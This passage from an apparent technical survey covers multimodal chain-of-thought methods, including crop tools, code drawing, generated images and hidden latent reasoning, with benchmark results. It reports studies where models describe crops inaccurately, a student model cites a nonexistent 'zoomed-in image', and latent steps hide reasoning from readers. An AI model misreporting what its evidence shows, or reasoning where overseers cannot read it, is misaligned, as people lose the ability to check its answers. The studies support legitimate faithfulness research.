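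Yamaguchi and colleagues' remedy is to compute two sets of probabilities for the next token, one from the image x and the other from the rationale r, and multiply them:

p̂(y) ∝ p(y | x, q) × p(y | r, q)^λ

The exponent λ sets the influence of the rationale. In one example, the model was asked whether a fence is made of cement or aluminium. It answered "metal", although it had written "aluminium" in its rationale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image gives "metal" a probability of 0.6 and "aluminium" 0.4, while the rationale gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the method selects "aluminium". The method also produced the right answer in the actual example.

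Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on GQA was 45.3% without a chain, 41.8% with an ordinary chain and 46.1% with the new method. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.7% without a chain, 61.3% with an ordinary chain and 70.6% with the new method. The chains must therefore have contained useful information that the models had failed to use. With this method, better rationales from GPT-4 improved the results on GQA, and unrelated ones made them worse.

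If a model's answer doesn't have to depend on its rationale, a correct answer doesn't show that the rationale is true. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions, and checks only the descriptions against the image. It calls a chain visually faithful if its descriptions are accurate. Some models gave correct answers after false descriptions, and others described the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

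Checking visual faithfulness is easier than checking whether the steps give the real reasons for an answer, because a person or another model can compare each description with the image. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, the best automatic judge agreed closely with people on which steps were descriptions (a correlation of 0.93) but less closely on whether those descriptions were accurate (0.69).

### A reasoning direction from a text model

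Some of the best evidence that chains of thought share a mechanism across text and images comes from changing a model's internal vectors. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *L2V-CoT*, took 400 science and mathematics questions with two kinds of written answers, one with long reasoning and one without. They ran both through a text-only reasoning model and averaged the difference between its internal vectors:

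d = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(cᵢ) − h(aᵢ)]

Here h(cᵢ) is the vector for the answer with reasoning and h(aᵢ) the vector for the direct answer. The result, d, is a direction that roughly stands for "reason step by step". The researchers then added it to the vectors of a vision-language model while it worked on questions about images:

h′ = h + α · d

The number α sets the strength of the change, and the model's vector is then scaled back to its original length. The method required no training.

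Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points across four vision-language models and five benchmarks. The models wrote longer answers, especially on mathematics. On MMStar, which reports perception and reasoning separately, all four gained more on reasoning. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, reasoning improved by 3.2 points and perception by 0.8. A direction that came only from text thus affected performance on images in much the same way as written steps do.

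The paper's "Non-CoT" baseline already used a prompt requesting a step-by-step answer, according to its appendix. The 3.7 points are therefore a gain over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, not over direct answering. Adding worked demonstrations to the prompt instead lowered average accuracy by about two points in every model, much as worked examples can harm reasoning models' performance on text.

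Why the direction still works in a different model is less clear. The two models' vectors have different lengths, so Zhan and colleagues treated d as a signal, kept only its slow variations and resampled it to the right length. But the order of the numbers in such a vector is largely arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for neighbouring numbers to be related. The conversion method clearly mattered, since a simpler one lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista from 60.5% to 49.5%. A direction taken from the vision-language model itself helped only a little.

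If the result holds up, it shows that text and vision-language models share a way of switching into step-by-step reasoning. This is plausible because a vision-language model usually starts as a language model. The result doesn't show that the steps help for the same reason in both cases, and switching into step-by-step reasoning can't supply visual details that the model failed to detect.

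## Reasoning steps that are themselves images

Some systems let a model use new pictures as reasoning steps, which it can obtain in three ways:

- *Cropping:* the model specifies a region of the original, and software returns an enlarged copy of it.
- *Drawing with code:* the model writes a program that produces a picture.
- *Generating:* the model produces a new picture itself or calls an image generator.

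A crop can add detail missing from the encoded image, for instance because the system shrank a large photograph first. If a photograph shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels across, a sign 80 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide, less than the width of one image token in Qwen 3 VL. A crop from the original restores all 80 pixels. A drawn or generated picture can put information the model already has into a form that is easier to use, but it usually adds nothing new about the original.

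### Looking again

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presents o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to use images within their chain of thought. They could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture the user had uploaded. In one example, a user sends a photograph of a notebook and asks what is written in it. The model detects that the writing is upside down, rotates the picture and crops it to the lower part to read the text.

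With such tools, o3 scored 95.7% on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. OpenAI compared this score with those of its earlier models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of cropping. The company also warned that models using these tools sometimes cropped unnecessarily or misread a picture after cropping it correctly.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, built an open system of this kind from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After each written step, the model either answers or gives the coordinates of a box. Software then adds the enlarged contents of the box to the context, and the model continues. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

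R = R_acc + R_format + R_tool

where R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format the right layout. The model earns R_tool only if its answer is correct and it has made at least one crop. Without this bonus, it soon stopped cropping. With it, the model first cropped clumsily, then very often, and finally less often but more accurately.

Accuracy on V* rose from 71.2% to 90.1%. But the researchers also trained a version on the same data that reasoned only in text. HR-Bench asks similar questions about images at 4K and 8K resolution. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

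| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Trained to reason only in text | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| DeepEyes, with crops | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that visual steps are essential for tasks with fine detail, but their table supports this only for the largest images. Training without crops produced 17.3 of the 18.9 points of improvement on V* and did as well as training with crops on HR-Bench 4K.

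The system could also use a tool that was not part of its training. When the researchers described a rotation tool in the prompt, accuracy on images with rotated text rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

### Whether the model uses the crop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether a visible crop shows what evidence the model relied on, as it seems to. They call a model faithful if what it writes after a crop agrees with what the crop contains, so a model that crops the wrong region is still faithful if it then reports that the object isn't in the crop.

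They replaced each model's first crop on V* with one that contained the object in question or with a random one that didn't. They then checked what the model wrote next. The table gives the error rates in per cent:

| Model | Denies an object that is in the crop | Claims to see an object that is not in the crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 |
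| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 |

Almost all of DeepEyes's outputs described the object as visible, and most of CodeV's described it as not visible, so the outputs depended very little on the crop. CodeV's training rewarded cropping the right region, but evidently didn't teach the model to base its output on the crop.

The first three models used their tools on more than 94% of questions, yet the tools raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes to find out why. Accuracy on V* *without* tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate of false claims about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. They argue that the model became able to answer more of the questions from the whole image, so it received the reward regardless of what it wrote about the crop.

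FaithTwI is their remedy. During training, they keep only questions that satisfy

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. They recalculate this as the model improves, because a question that once required a crop may stop requiring one. FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V*, compared with 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and made far fewer errors about its crops. Unfaithful cropping is therefore not an unavoidable feature of the method. The choice of questions may not deserve all the credit, however. The researchers also created questions with the relevant part of the image hidden, for which the correct response was that the question had no answer. This directly teaches a model to notice missing evidence.

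Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, measured the effect of crops on the final answer. In one condition they replaced the crops in finished chains with crops of the wrong region, and in another they had GPT-4o insert errors into the text. For DeepEyes, accuracy changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Wrong crops (points) | Errors in the text (points) |
|---|---|---|
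| V* | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 |

Wrong crops produced no statistically significant changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepEyes largely ignores its visual evidence. A narrower conclusion is safer, because the model could still see the original image and may not have needed the crop. But the crops often couldn't have supported the answer. When GPT-4o answered from DeepEyes' crops alone, it was right on 59% of V* questions and 26% of HR-Bench 8K questions, though some of these failures may be GPT-4o's own reading errors.

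Liu and colleagues then rewarded a model for crops that let a second model answer the question, with a larger reward for smaller crops. Without the preference for small crops, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the whole image. After training with the full reward, the second model could answer 76% of V* questions from the crops, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner, the system they had started from. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, a significant but modest effect. More faithful chains were not consistently more accurate.

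### Drawing with code

A model that can write only text can still draw by writing a program. Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024), in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4o which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching it on the right and going down. When it reasoned in words, it answered "b". Their method has the model draw first:

1. The prompt asks for Python code that visualises the question and tells the model not to answer yet.
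2. GPT-4o writes code for a circle of radius 50 around the point (0, 0) and a line from (50, 0) down to (50, −100).
3. A Python interpreter runs the code and returns the picture.
4. GPT-4o looks at the picture and recognises a "q".

The code already contains everything needed for the answer, but the picture turns a spatial reasoning problem into letter recognition, which GPT-4o does much better.

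The researchers also tested ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. A language model receives these characters as a sequence of tokens, so it can't see the shape that they form on a page. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Task | Direct answering | Text steps | Drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19.6 | 21.6 | 66.0 |
| English words | 24.8 | 27.2 | 66.4 |
| Japanese characters | 1.1 | 1.1 | 73.8 |

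Without drawings, GPT-4o recognised words only in the two styles that form the picture from the word's own letters. In one of these styles it could read the word directly, and drawing lowered its accuracy from 100% to 42.1%. GPT-4o also had to use some judgement about what to draw. When the researchers showed it the typed characters as an image without letting it redraw them, it recognised only 22.0% of the words.

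Recognition remained the main source of error. GPT-4o read only 80.8% of the original handwritten digits correctly, so it would have made many mistakes even with perfect drawings. On navigation problems, GPT-4o did well reasoning in words when the map was a square grid and less well when it was a circle, hexagon or triangle. Coordinates describe a grid easily, which is also why pictures didn't help with mazes in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

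All these problems begin as text. Visual Sketchpad, a method from 2024, applies code to a picture that the user supplies. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) describes each step with two formulas:

tᵢ, oᵢ = M(q, I, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

I′ = G(I, oᵢ)

At each step, the model reads the question, the image and the earlier steps, then writes a thought and some code. A program runs the code on the image and returns the new version. In a geometry problem, for example, the code could join two corners of a figure, and the model would then examine the figure with the extra line. The code can also call specialised vision models that label objects, trace their outlines or estimate how far away they are. In these cases, the new image contains information that the language model might not have had. The paper uses code rather than an image generator because image generators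 were poor at drawing fine detail.

### Generating a new picture

*Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) argues that tools such as cropping restrict a model to a limited set of operations on pictures the user has supplied. It proposes a model that produces its own visual steps whenever it needs them. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the model observes the last picture, reasons about it, plans a new drawing and draws it.

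Suppose a model is shown a sheet of paper that has been folded twice and punched, and has to find where the holes will be after unfolding. The model could draw the sheet with one fold open, use this drawing to work out where the mirrored hole belongs, and then draw the sheet fully open. Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, a 2025 method, uses generated pictures in a similar way for spatial problems.

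The frames of a generated video can also be reasoning steps. Each frame shows a later state of the scene, so a model could predict where a rolling ball will stop by generating its path and reading the last frame. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists TwiFF-Bench, a benchmark of 1,078 problems for reasoning with such future frames. As with other generated pictures, an error in one frame, such as the ball passing through a wall, can lead to the wrong answer even if all the later frames look natural.

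### The value of a good drawing

MIRA, the benchmark of problems that people would typically solve with a sketch, shows how much pictures can help if they are correct. Zhou and colleagues tested models in three ways: with direct answering, with written steps, and with written steps plus the handmade intermediate pictures. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Direct answering | Text steps | Text steps and supplied pictures |
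|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| o3 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.1 | 11.5 | 16.2 |

The models didn't draw these pictures, so the last column measures how much a good drawing helps, not how well the models can make one. In one problem, the model has to find the smallest convex outline around each of two sets of points, then count the red dots where the outlines overlap. Finding the outlines was the hardest part for GPT-5, which tried to do this in words and failed. When it was given a picture with both outlines drawn in, it correctly counted four dots.

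Pictures helped with some subjects far more than others. Across the 15 commercial models, average accuracy on physics problems rose from 20.6% with direct answering to 40.0% with the pictures. On puzzles it rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%. Even with good drawings, GPT-5 got almost three quarters of the benchmark wrong, so the lack of a drawing explains only some of its errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether better text could replace the pictures by writing reasoning instructions for each type of task. These instructions improved the commercial models by an average of 1.4 points over general instructions, compared with 4.7 points for the pictures. The researchers take this as evidence that text can't convey some of the information in the pictures. But the comparison isn't equal, because each picture shows an intermediate result for one problem, while the instructions can explain how to approach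 a whole type of task. A fairer test would supply the same result in words, such as a list of the corners of each outline.

### Being helped by a picture and depending on it

Yan and colleagues let the models choose their own visual steps. Their benchmark has 1,200 problems in 12 categories, covering diagrams, three-dimensional scenes and real-world images. To remove problems that could be solved from a description, they had one model write a detailed caption of each image and another answer from the caption alone. They discarded any problem that the second model solved in at least three of five attempts.

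They compared four conditions:

- *Text steps:* the model reasons in words about the original image.
- *Planned actions:* the model may propose visual actions, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, but nobody carries them out.
- *Drawn actions:* a separate program edits the image as requested and returns it.
- *Corrupted drawings:* the model receives an edited image with important details changed, but no warning about this.

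Overall accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | Text steps | Planned actions | Drawn actions | Corrupted drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

These numbers answer two different questions:

help = accuracy with drawn actions − accuracy with text steps

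dependence = accuracy with drawn actions − accuracy with corrupted drawings

For GPT-5.5, help is −5.6 points and dependence is +2.3. Asking for drawings lowered its accuracy, and false drawings lowered it further, so the model was using the drawings to some extent. For o3, help is about zero and dependence is +4.4.

The contrast is clearest in three-dimensional scenes. Averaged over the four models, accuracy there was 63.4% with text steps, 63.6% with drawn actions and 50.0% with corrupted drawings. Correct drawings barely helped, but the models could still be misled by wrong ones. In one case, o3 correctly counted two objects, but changed its answer to five when the markers in the drawing were wrong.

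Wrong crops hardly affected DeepEyes, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests changed the pictures in different ways. A corrupted drawing contains a plausible wrong answer, while a crop of the wrong region usually just lacks the answer, and the model can go back to the original image.

The true dependence may be greater than the table suggests, because many corruptions didn't work as intended. People checked 120 of them against five criteria, and only 68 had no failures. In those 68 cases, accuracy was 8.8 points lower with the corrupted drawing than with the correct one, though this is a small sample.

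GPT-5.5's losses were largest in geometry, where it scored 81% with text steps, 60% with planned actions and 46% with drawn ones. Bad drawings can't explain the whole drop, because 21 of the 35 points were lost with planned actions, before any picture was drawn. The instructions may have contributed, since the prompt for text steps called for a complete solution while the other prompts called for one step at a time.

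GPT-5.4 also scored the most important visual step in each chain on a scale from 0 to 1. The requested actions were nearly always relevant, with average scores from 0.96 to 0.99. The drawings matched the requests much less well, at 0.59 to 0.63, so Yan and colleagues consider drawing the main bottleneck. But even drawings that matched their requests exactly made little difference to accuracy compared with planned actions. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower on diagrams, 0.3 points higher in three-dimensional scenes and 0.9 points higher on real-world images.

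MIRA's pictures probably helped more because they contained solved parts of the problem. A highlight around an object the model has already found adds little. The two benchmarks also used different models and problems, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are newer than the models tested on MIRA but predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Pictures in training but not in use

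Perhaps a model needs visual steps only while it learns. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, propose a method called V2T, which trains two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher learns from worked solutions that alternate text and pictures. The student sees only the original image and learns to write the same text while matching the teacher's probabilities for each token:

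L = L_text + 0.1 × L_KD

L_text measures how badly the student predicts the written solution, and L_KD measures how far its probabilities are from those of the teacher, which is given all the intermediate pictures. If the teacher gives "red" a probability of 0.9 when given an enlarged crop, the student has to learn to do the same from the whole photograph. When the intermediate picture is a crop, V2T can also train the student to attend to the same region as the teacher.

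On 800 new problems, the original model scored 57.6%, the teacher 61.2% and the student 75.5%. The teacher was tested without the images it had learned to rely on, so the student's higher score doesn't show that reasoning in text is better than reasoning with pictures. The researchers also don't report how a model trained only on the written solutions did on these problems.

They do report this for a wider set of ten visual tests:

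| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no further training | 57.8 |
| Trained on the written solutions only | 56.2 |
| Teacher, tested without its pictures | 54.9 |
| Student, without attention training | 57.1 |
| Student, with attention training | 61.8 |

Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities gained only 0.9 points over training on the written solutions alone and left the student slightly below the untrained model. Attention training added 4.7 points. The student seems to have benefited from the pictures by learning where to look in the original image.

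Even this result is fragile. Yang and colleagues tried four combinations of weights for the two kinds of training, and only one produced this result. The other three scored between 56.2% and 56.7%, worse than no training. Each result also comes from a single training run.

A further experiment suggests that pictures stop being useful later in a solution. The researchers gave a model the first few steps of a correct solution and let it finish. On object-counting problems, it was right 64% of the time with three intermediate pictures and 56% when they removed the pictures but kept the text. With seven pictures, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 66% without them. By then the text may already have contained the important facts, much as in the experiments where Osaka and colleagues cut off access to the image.

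The student's written steps can also mislead a reader. In one chain, it writes that a "zoomed-in image" clearly shows a red traffic light. The answer is correct, but no such image exists. The student copied the phrase from solutions that contained crops.

DeepEyes became more accurate without tools as it learned to crop, which is some independent support for the idea that a model can do without its visual steps after training. But the version that Zheng and colleagues trained only in text reached 88.5% on V*, so pictures may not have been necessary during training either. The advantage of crops is uncertain even on very large images. When Yang and colleagues tested both models on HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyes scored 69.2%, while Vision-R1, which reasons only in text, scored 70.5%.

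Training with visual steps did little to reduce basic perception errors. GPT-4o classified 364 of the errors made by the model trained with visual steps as mistakes in perceiving or locating things, compared with 366 for the model trained on text alone.

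## Reasoning in hidden visual representations

A model can also reason about a picture by producing latent visual tokens, often called "latents", which are vectors that it takes back as input but never turns into text or an image. Researchers call this latent visual reasoning.

The idea is most attractive for things that take many words to describe, such as the edge of a torn piece of paper. To write a word, a model reduces a vector of several thousand numbers to one entry in its vocabulary. A latent keeps the whole vector, so it could in principle hold the shape of the edge, or the same edge turned by 90 degrees, for later steps to compare with the image. Latents also take far less computation than generated pictures, since current systems typically use only 6 to 12 at a time. Like written steps and unlike filler dots, they add serial computation.

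### How a latent step works

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe a procedure that four recent systems share:

1. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a marker that opens a latent block.
2. It computes its final-layer vector as usual, but instead of using the vector to choose a word, it feeds the vector back in as the next input.
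3. It repeats this for a set number of steps, K.
4. The system inserts an end marker, and the model goes back to writing text. Later tokens can attend to the latents as well as to the image and the earlier text.

Each latent is zₖ = f_θ(x, y, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁), where x is the image and question, y is the text so far, and f_θ is the network up to its last layer.

The model still has to learn what to put in these vectors. Pham and Ngo (2025), in *Multimodal Chain of Continuous Thought for Latent-Space Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model only on its text output. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.5%. The paper reports this as an 8% gain, which is relative to the baseline.

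Most systems give the model a more direct target. Each training problem comes with a helper image that shows a useful intermediate step, and an encoder turns the helper image into target vectors z*. The training loss has two parts:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, z, x) + γ · (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(ẑₖ, zₖ*)

The first part is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, weighted by γ, measures how far each latent ẑₖ is from its target. In a second stage, the developers usually drop the second part and train the model with reinforcement learning that rewards only the text.

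The four systems differ mainly in their targets:

| System | Source of the target vectors |
|---|---|
| LVR | The vectors for the relevant region, taken from an encoding of the whole image |
| LanteRn | A separate encoding of the helper image, averaged down to K vectors |
| ILVR | A slowly updated copy of the model that sees the helper image |
| Monet | The hidden states of a teacher model that sees the helper image |

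### Replacing the latents

Viveiros and colleagues, who had built LanteRn themselves, tested whether the four systems use their latents. They let each model open a latent block as usual and then replaced its contents with random noise, with zeros, or with the encoding of a crop from an unrelated image. In a fourth condition, the end marker came directly after the start marker, with nothing in between. The table shows accuracy on V*, in per cent, with the versions of LanteRn and Monet that had gone through reinforcement learning:

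| System | Own latents | Noise | Zeros | Unrelated crop | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63 | 60 | 65 | 61 | 46 |
| LVR | 80 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| LanteRn | 72 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| Monet | 82 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 78 |

For every model on V* and BLINK, at least one replacement kept accuracy within two points of the normal result. None of the four replacements contains any clue to the answer, so one such result is enough to show that the model didn't need the information in its latents. A drop under another replacement may only mean that the unusual input disrupted the model's processing. ILVR's accuracy fell 17 points with no latents but was slightly above normal with zeros, so the model seems to have needed some input between the markers, regardless of its content.

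Comparing the latents with the best of four replacements may somewhat understate their usefulness, and V* has only 191 questions. But the result was the same on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, which supplied most of the training data for LVR, LanteRn and Monet. No model's own latents significantly outperformed all four replacements. The clearest exception was on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles unlike the training data. Monet before reinforcement learning scored 36.3% there with its own latents and at most 31.1% with replacements, but always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%.

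Poor latents could explain these results, since a model gains little from using vectors that contain nothing useful. To test this, the researchers supplied the correct target vectors on VisCoT. Monet's score rose from 83% to 86%, but replacing its latents with zeros had already raised it to 85%. The other systems also gained little or nothing over the best replacement.

### Why the models ignore them

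One of the two causes Viveiros and colleagues found is the training data. Most helper images were crops or lightly marked copies of the input, so they contained almost nothing that wasn't already in it. When the researchers trained a version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholder tokens instead of latents, it reached 79% on held-out problems, the same as the normal version with correct latents.

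They then covered the relevant region in the input image but left it visible in the helper image. The retrained model scored 75% with correct latents and 59 to 61% with replacements. It had learned to use the latents because it could no longer find the information elsewhere.

A more natural test used shapes made of squares, like the pieces in Tetris. The model sees shape A, a rotated copy of it called B, and a third shape C. It has to choose which of four options shows C after the same rotation. A crop is no help here, so the helper image shows the result of a rotation. After training on 4,000 such problems, LanteRn had the following accuracy on 400 new ones:

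| Latents | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct target vectors | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| From a random helper image | 30 |
| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |

Guessing would score 25%, and a model trained with placeholder tokens scored 34%. So the model could make good use of correct latents but couldn't produce them. The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because in the researchers' example the helper image appears to be shape C already turned by the right angle, so the model only has to match it to one of the options. The hard part is rotating the shape, and the model's own latents did no better at that than placeholders.

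The second cause is that the latents collapse, becoming nearly the same for every problem. The latents for different VisCoT problems had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The targets varied much more in three of the four systems, with average similarities of 0.22 to 0.60, but Monet's targets were already almost identical. When the researchers ranked 300 targets by similarity to a latent, the correct target was in the top ten at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

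Errors that build up from one latent to the next contribute to this, because latents are less exact than written tokens. Giving LVR the correct vectors for the first five positions raised the similarity between its sixth latent and the target from 0.45 to 0.49. But the first latent had a similarity of only 0.48, so most of the error was there from the start.

### Two other diagnoses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, had reached much the same result a few months earlier with Monet, LVR and a system called Mirage. The latents hardly changed when the researchers changed the image and question. Giving Monet the same vector for every latent in every problem moved its accuracy on V* from 82.7% to 83.3%. Mirage also kept its accuracy under nearly every replacement, except that one version fell from 77.0% to 35.5% when the latents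 were close to zero, because it began to repeat itself.

Monet was also asked 30 new questions about regions that its latents should have represented. It answered 76.7% correctly with the original image, but with only the latents it did worse than models guessing from the text of the question.

As an alternative, Li and colleagues had a model describe each helper image in words and trained a new system, CapImagine, to write such descriptions as it reasoned. CapImagine scored 85.9% on V* and Monet 83.3%. On two-dimensional transformations of shapes, where latents should have the greatest advantage, CapImagine scored 43.2%, Monet 32.4% and the model that both started from 38.4%. The descriptions explain only part of CapImagine's performance. The same training with a single placeholder instead of the descriptions still reached 82.7% on V*, and the researchers had also filtered the data heavily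 and picked the best version of the model during training. But Monet did worse when they retrained it on the same filtered data, so the data alone can't explain its disadvantage.

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the contents of the latents from the markers around them. They also built MVH, a system designed to test the latents fairly. Half of its targets summarise the whole image, and the other half represent parts relevant to the question. Its latents varied more between problems than those in ILVR and Monet, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96 or more.

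The contents of the latents still hardly mattered. Replacing them changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points across MVH, ILVR and Monet, each at two stages of training. When the researchers blanked out the image but kept the latents that MVH had produced from it, accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the image. When given latents from another problem, the models chose that problem's answer 5 to 13% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance.

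The markers did matter in some systems. Guo and colleagues looked at problems that a model solved with latents but not without them. Most versions of MVH and ILVR still solved 78 to 100% of these with only the two markers and nothing between them. When the researchers set the markers' vectors to zero, two versions lost about 60 points, mostly because they kept opening new latent blocks and never finished. Monet lost at most 2 points. The markers seem to switch a model into a different way of answering, but only after certain kinds of training.

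All three studies found that the contents of the latents have little effect on the answer, but their explanations differ. Collapse can't be the whole explanation, since MVH's latents varied and its answers still didn't depend on them. This fits the other cause that Viveiros and colleagues proposed, because all these systems still had access to the full image when they answered. The role of the markers is less settled. Leaving nothing between them lowered ILVR's score on V* by 17 points in Viveiros and colleagues' tests, while ILVR's performance mostly held up in Guo and colleagues' tests. The two groups used versions of ILVR with different training data, which may account for the difference.

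### Making the answer depend on the latents

Several systems from late 2026 are designed to fix this. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) takes the most direct approach by removing the image before the model answers. Its system, CVRR, takes the vectors at the question's positions after the model has read the image, updates them several times using the image again, and then discards everything else that contains visual information.

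CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, while LVR, Monet and four similar systems reached at most 39.8% when Park and colleagues retrained them under the same restriction. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model CVRR was built from, scored 80.6% after normal training on the same data, one question fewer than CVRR. The results show that a model can be made to rely on hidden steps without losing accuracy, but not that the steps improve accuracy much. The hidden states do carry visual content. When the researchers replaced each state with the one from a similar image with the same question, accuracy on MMVP, a benchmark of such image pairs, fell from 73.3% to 26.7%.

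Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, keep the image available but penalise the model for ignoring its latents. Their method, AnchorSim, computes the next-token probabilities twice during training, once with the latents and once with the latents hidden:

L = L_distill − λ · D(p with latents, p without latents)

D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so the loss is lower when the latents change the prediction. On its own, this would reward even harmful changes, so the term L_distill trains the model to match a copy of itself that has access to the correct answer.

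Before this training, disturbing the first block of latents changed 15 to 17% of the model's final answers and didn't lower its accuracy. Afterwards, the same disturbance changed 29 to 37% of them and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The trained model averaged 62.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But an earlier stage of training, without the new objective, had already reached 59.7%, so the objective added only 2.7 of the 13.5 points. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from two benchmarks that had supplied some of the training data. The most encouraging result is the 9.1 points the new objective added on CV-Bench's questions about depth and distance, which are hard to answer precisely in words.

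Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, train the latents that the model itself produces, pulling them towards the relevant part of the image and away from parts of other images. They first showed that LVR responds little to changes in an image. Edits such as changing a mug's colour changed the correct answer in more than 80% of cases, but LVR changed its own answer in only 6 to 13%. The model had the whole edited image as input, so the failure is in the whole model, not just its latents.

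Their system, ReaLVR, averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for LVR. Replacing ReaLVR's most important latents lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11 points, compared with 4 for LVR. A version with 235 billion weights beat direct answering by 1.2 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks. Latents can therefore be made to affect the answer, even in large models, but the gains so far are mostly small.

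### What a reader loses

A reader can check a written description or a crop against the picture, but not a latent. Xiao and colleagues took 376 latents from one version of ReaLVR and passed them through the layer that normally turns vectors into words. Every one came out as an opening angle bracket, probably because the end marker starts with that character. The latents still contained some information, since a simple classifier could use them to identify the type of task with 99.9% accuracy, but knowing the type of task doesn't explain the model's answer.

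The text around the latents can also be misleading. When Viveiros and colleagues removed Monet's latents, the model still generated text stating that it would create an enlarged image of a sandwich, and then continued as if it had one.

Hidden steps can be readable. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains latents on pictures of written solutions and requires a separate decoder to recover the text from the latents. With 32 latents, the system solved 63.8% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 37.8% for an earlier method whose latents could not be decoded into reasoning. The decoder can recover text because the steps were originally written in words. A latent that holds the shape of a torn edge has no such text to recover, although a decoder might be able to draw the shape.

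Luo and colleagues disturbed the text and the latents separately in four earlier systems, and in most cases disturbing the text did much more damage. The answers still depended mostly on the words, so for now, people who read only the text may be missing less than it seems. Methods like AnchorSim aim to make answers depend more on the latents, and if they succeed, more of the reasoning will take place in a form nobody can read.

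## Whether failures lie in seeing, in describing or in reasoning

A model interpreting an image can fail at three stages. It may not see a detail, because the image tokens don't capture it or because the rest of the network can't use them. It may see the detail but lose it when describing the image in words. Or it may describe everything correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion.

The remedy depends on whether a model fails at seeing, describing or reasoning. Crops and finer image tokens help it see. Drawings and latent visual tokens are supposed to remove the need to describe the image in words. If the reasoning fails, neither approach will help much, and developers have to improve the language model.

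### One puzzle, three failures

The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for testing models, includes a puzzle in which the model has to find the tiger with no ears in a picture of 49 tigers in a seven-by-seven grid. The earless tiger is in row 4, column 7.

Suppose the picture is 448 pixels wide. Each tiger is then 64 pixels across, which Qwen 3 VL turns into four image tokens, and an ear covers only a few pixels. The model could fail in any of these ways:

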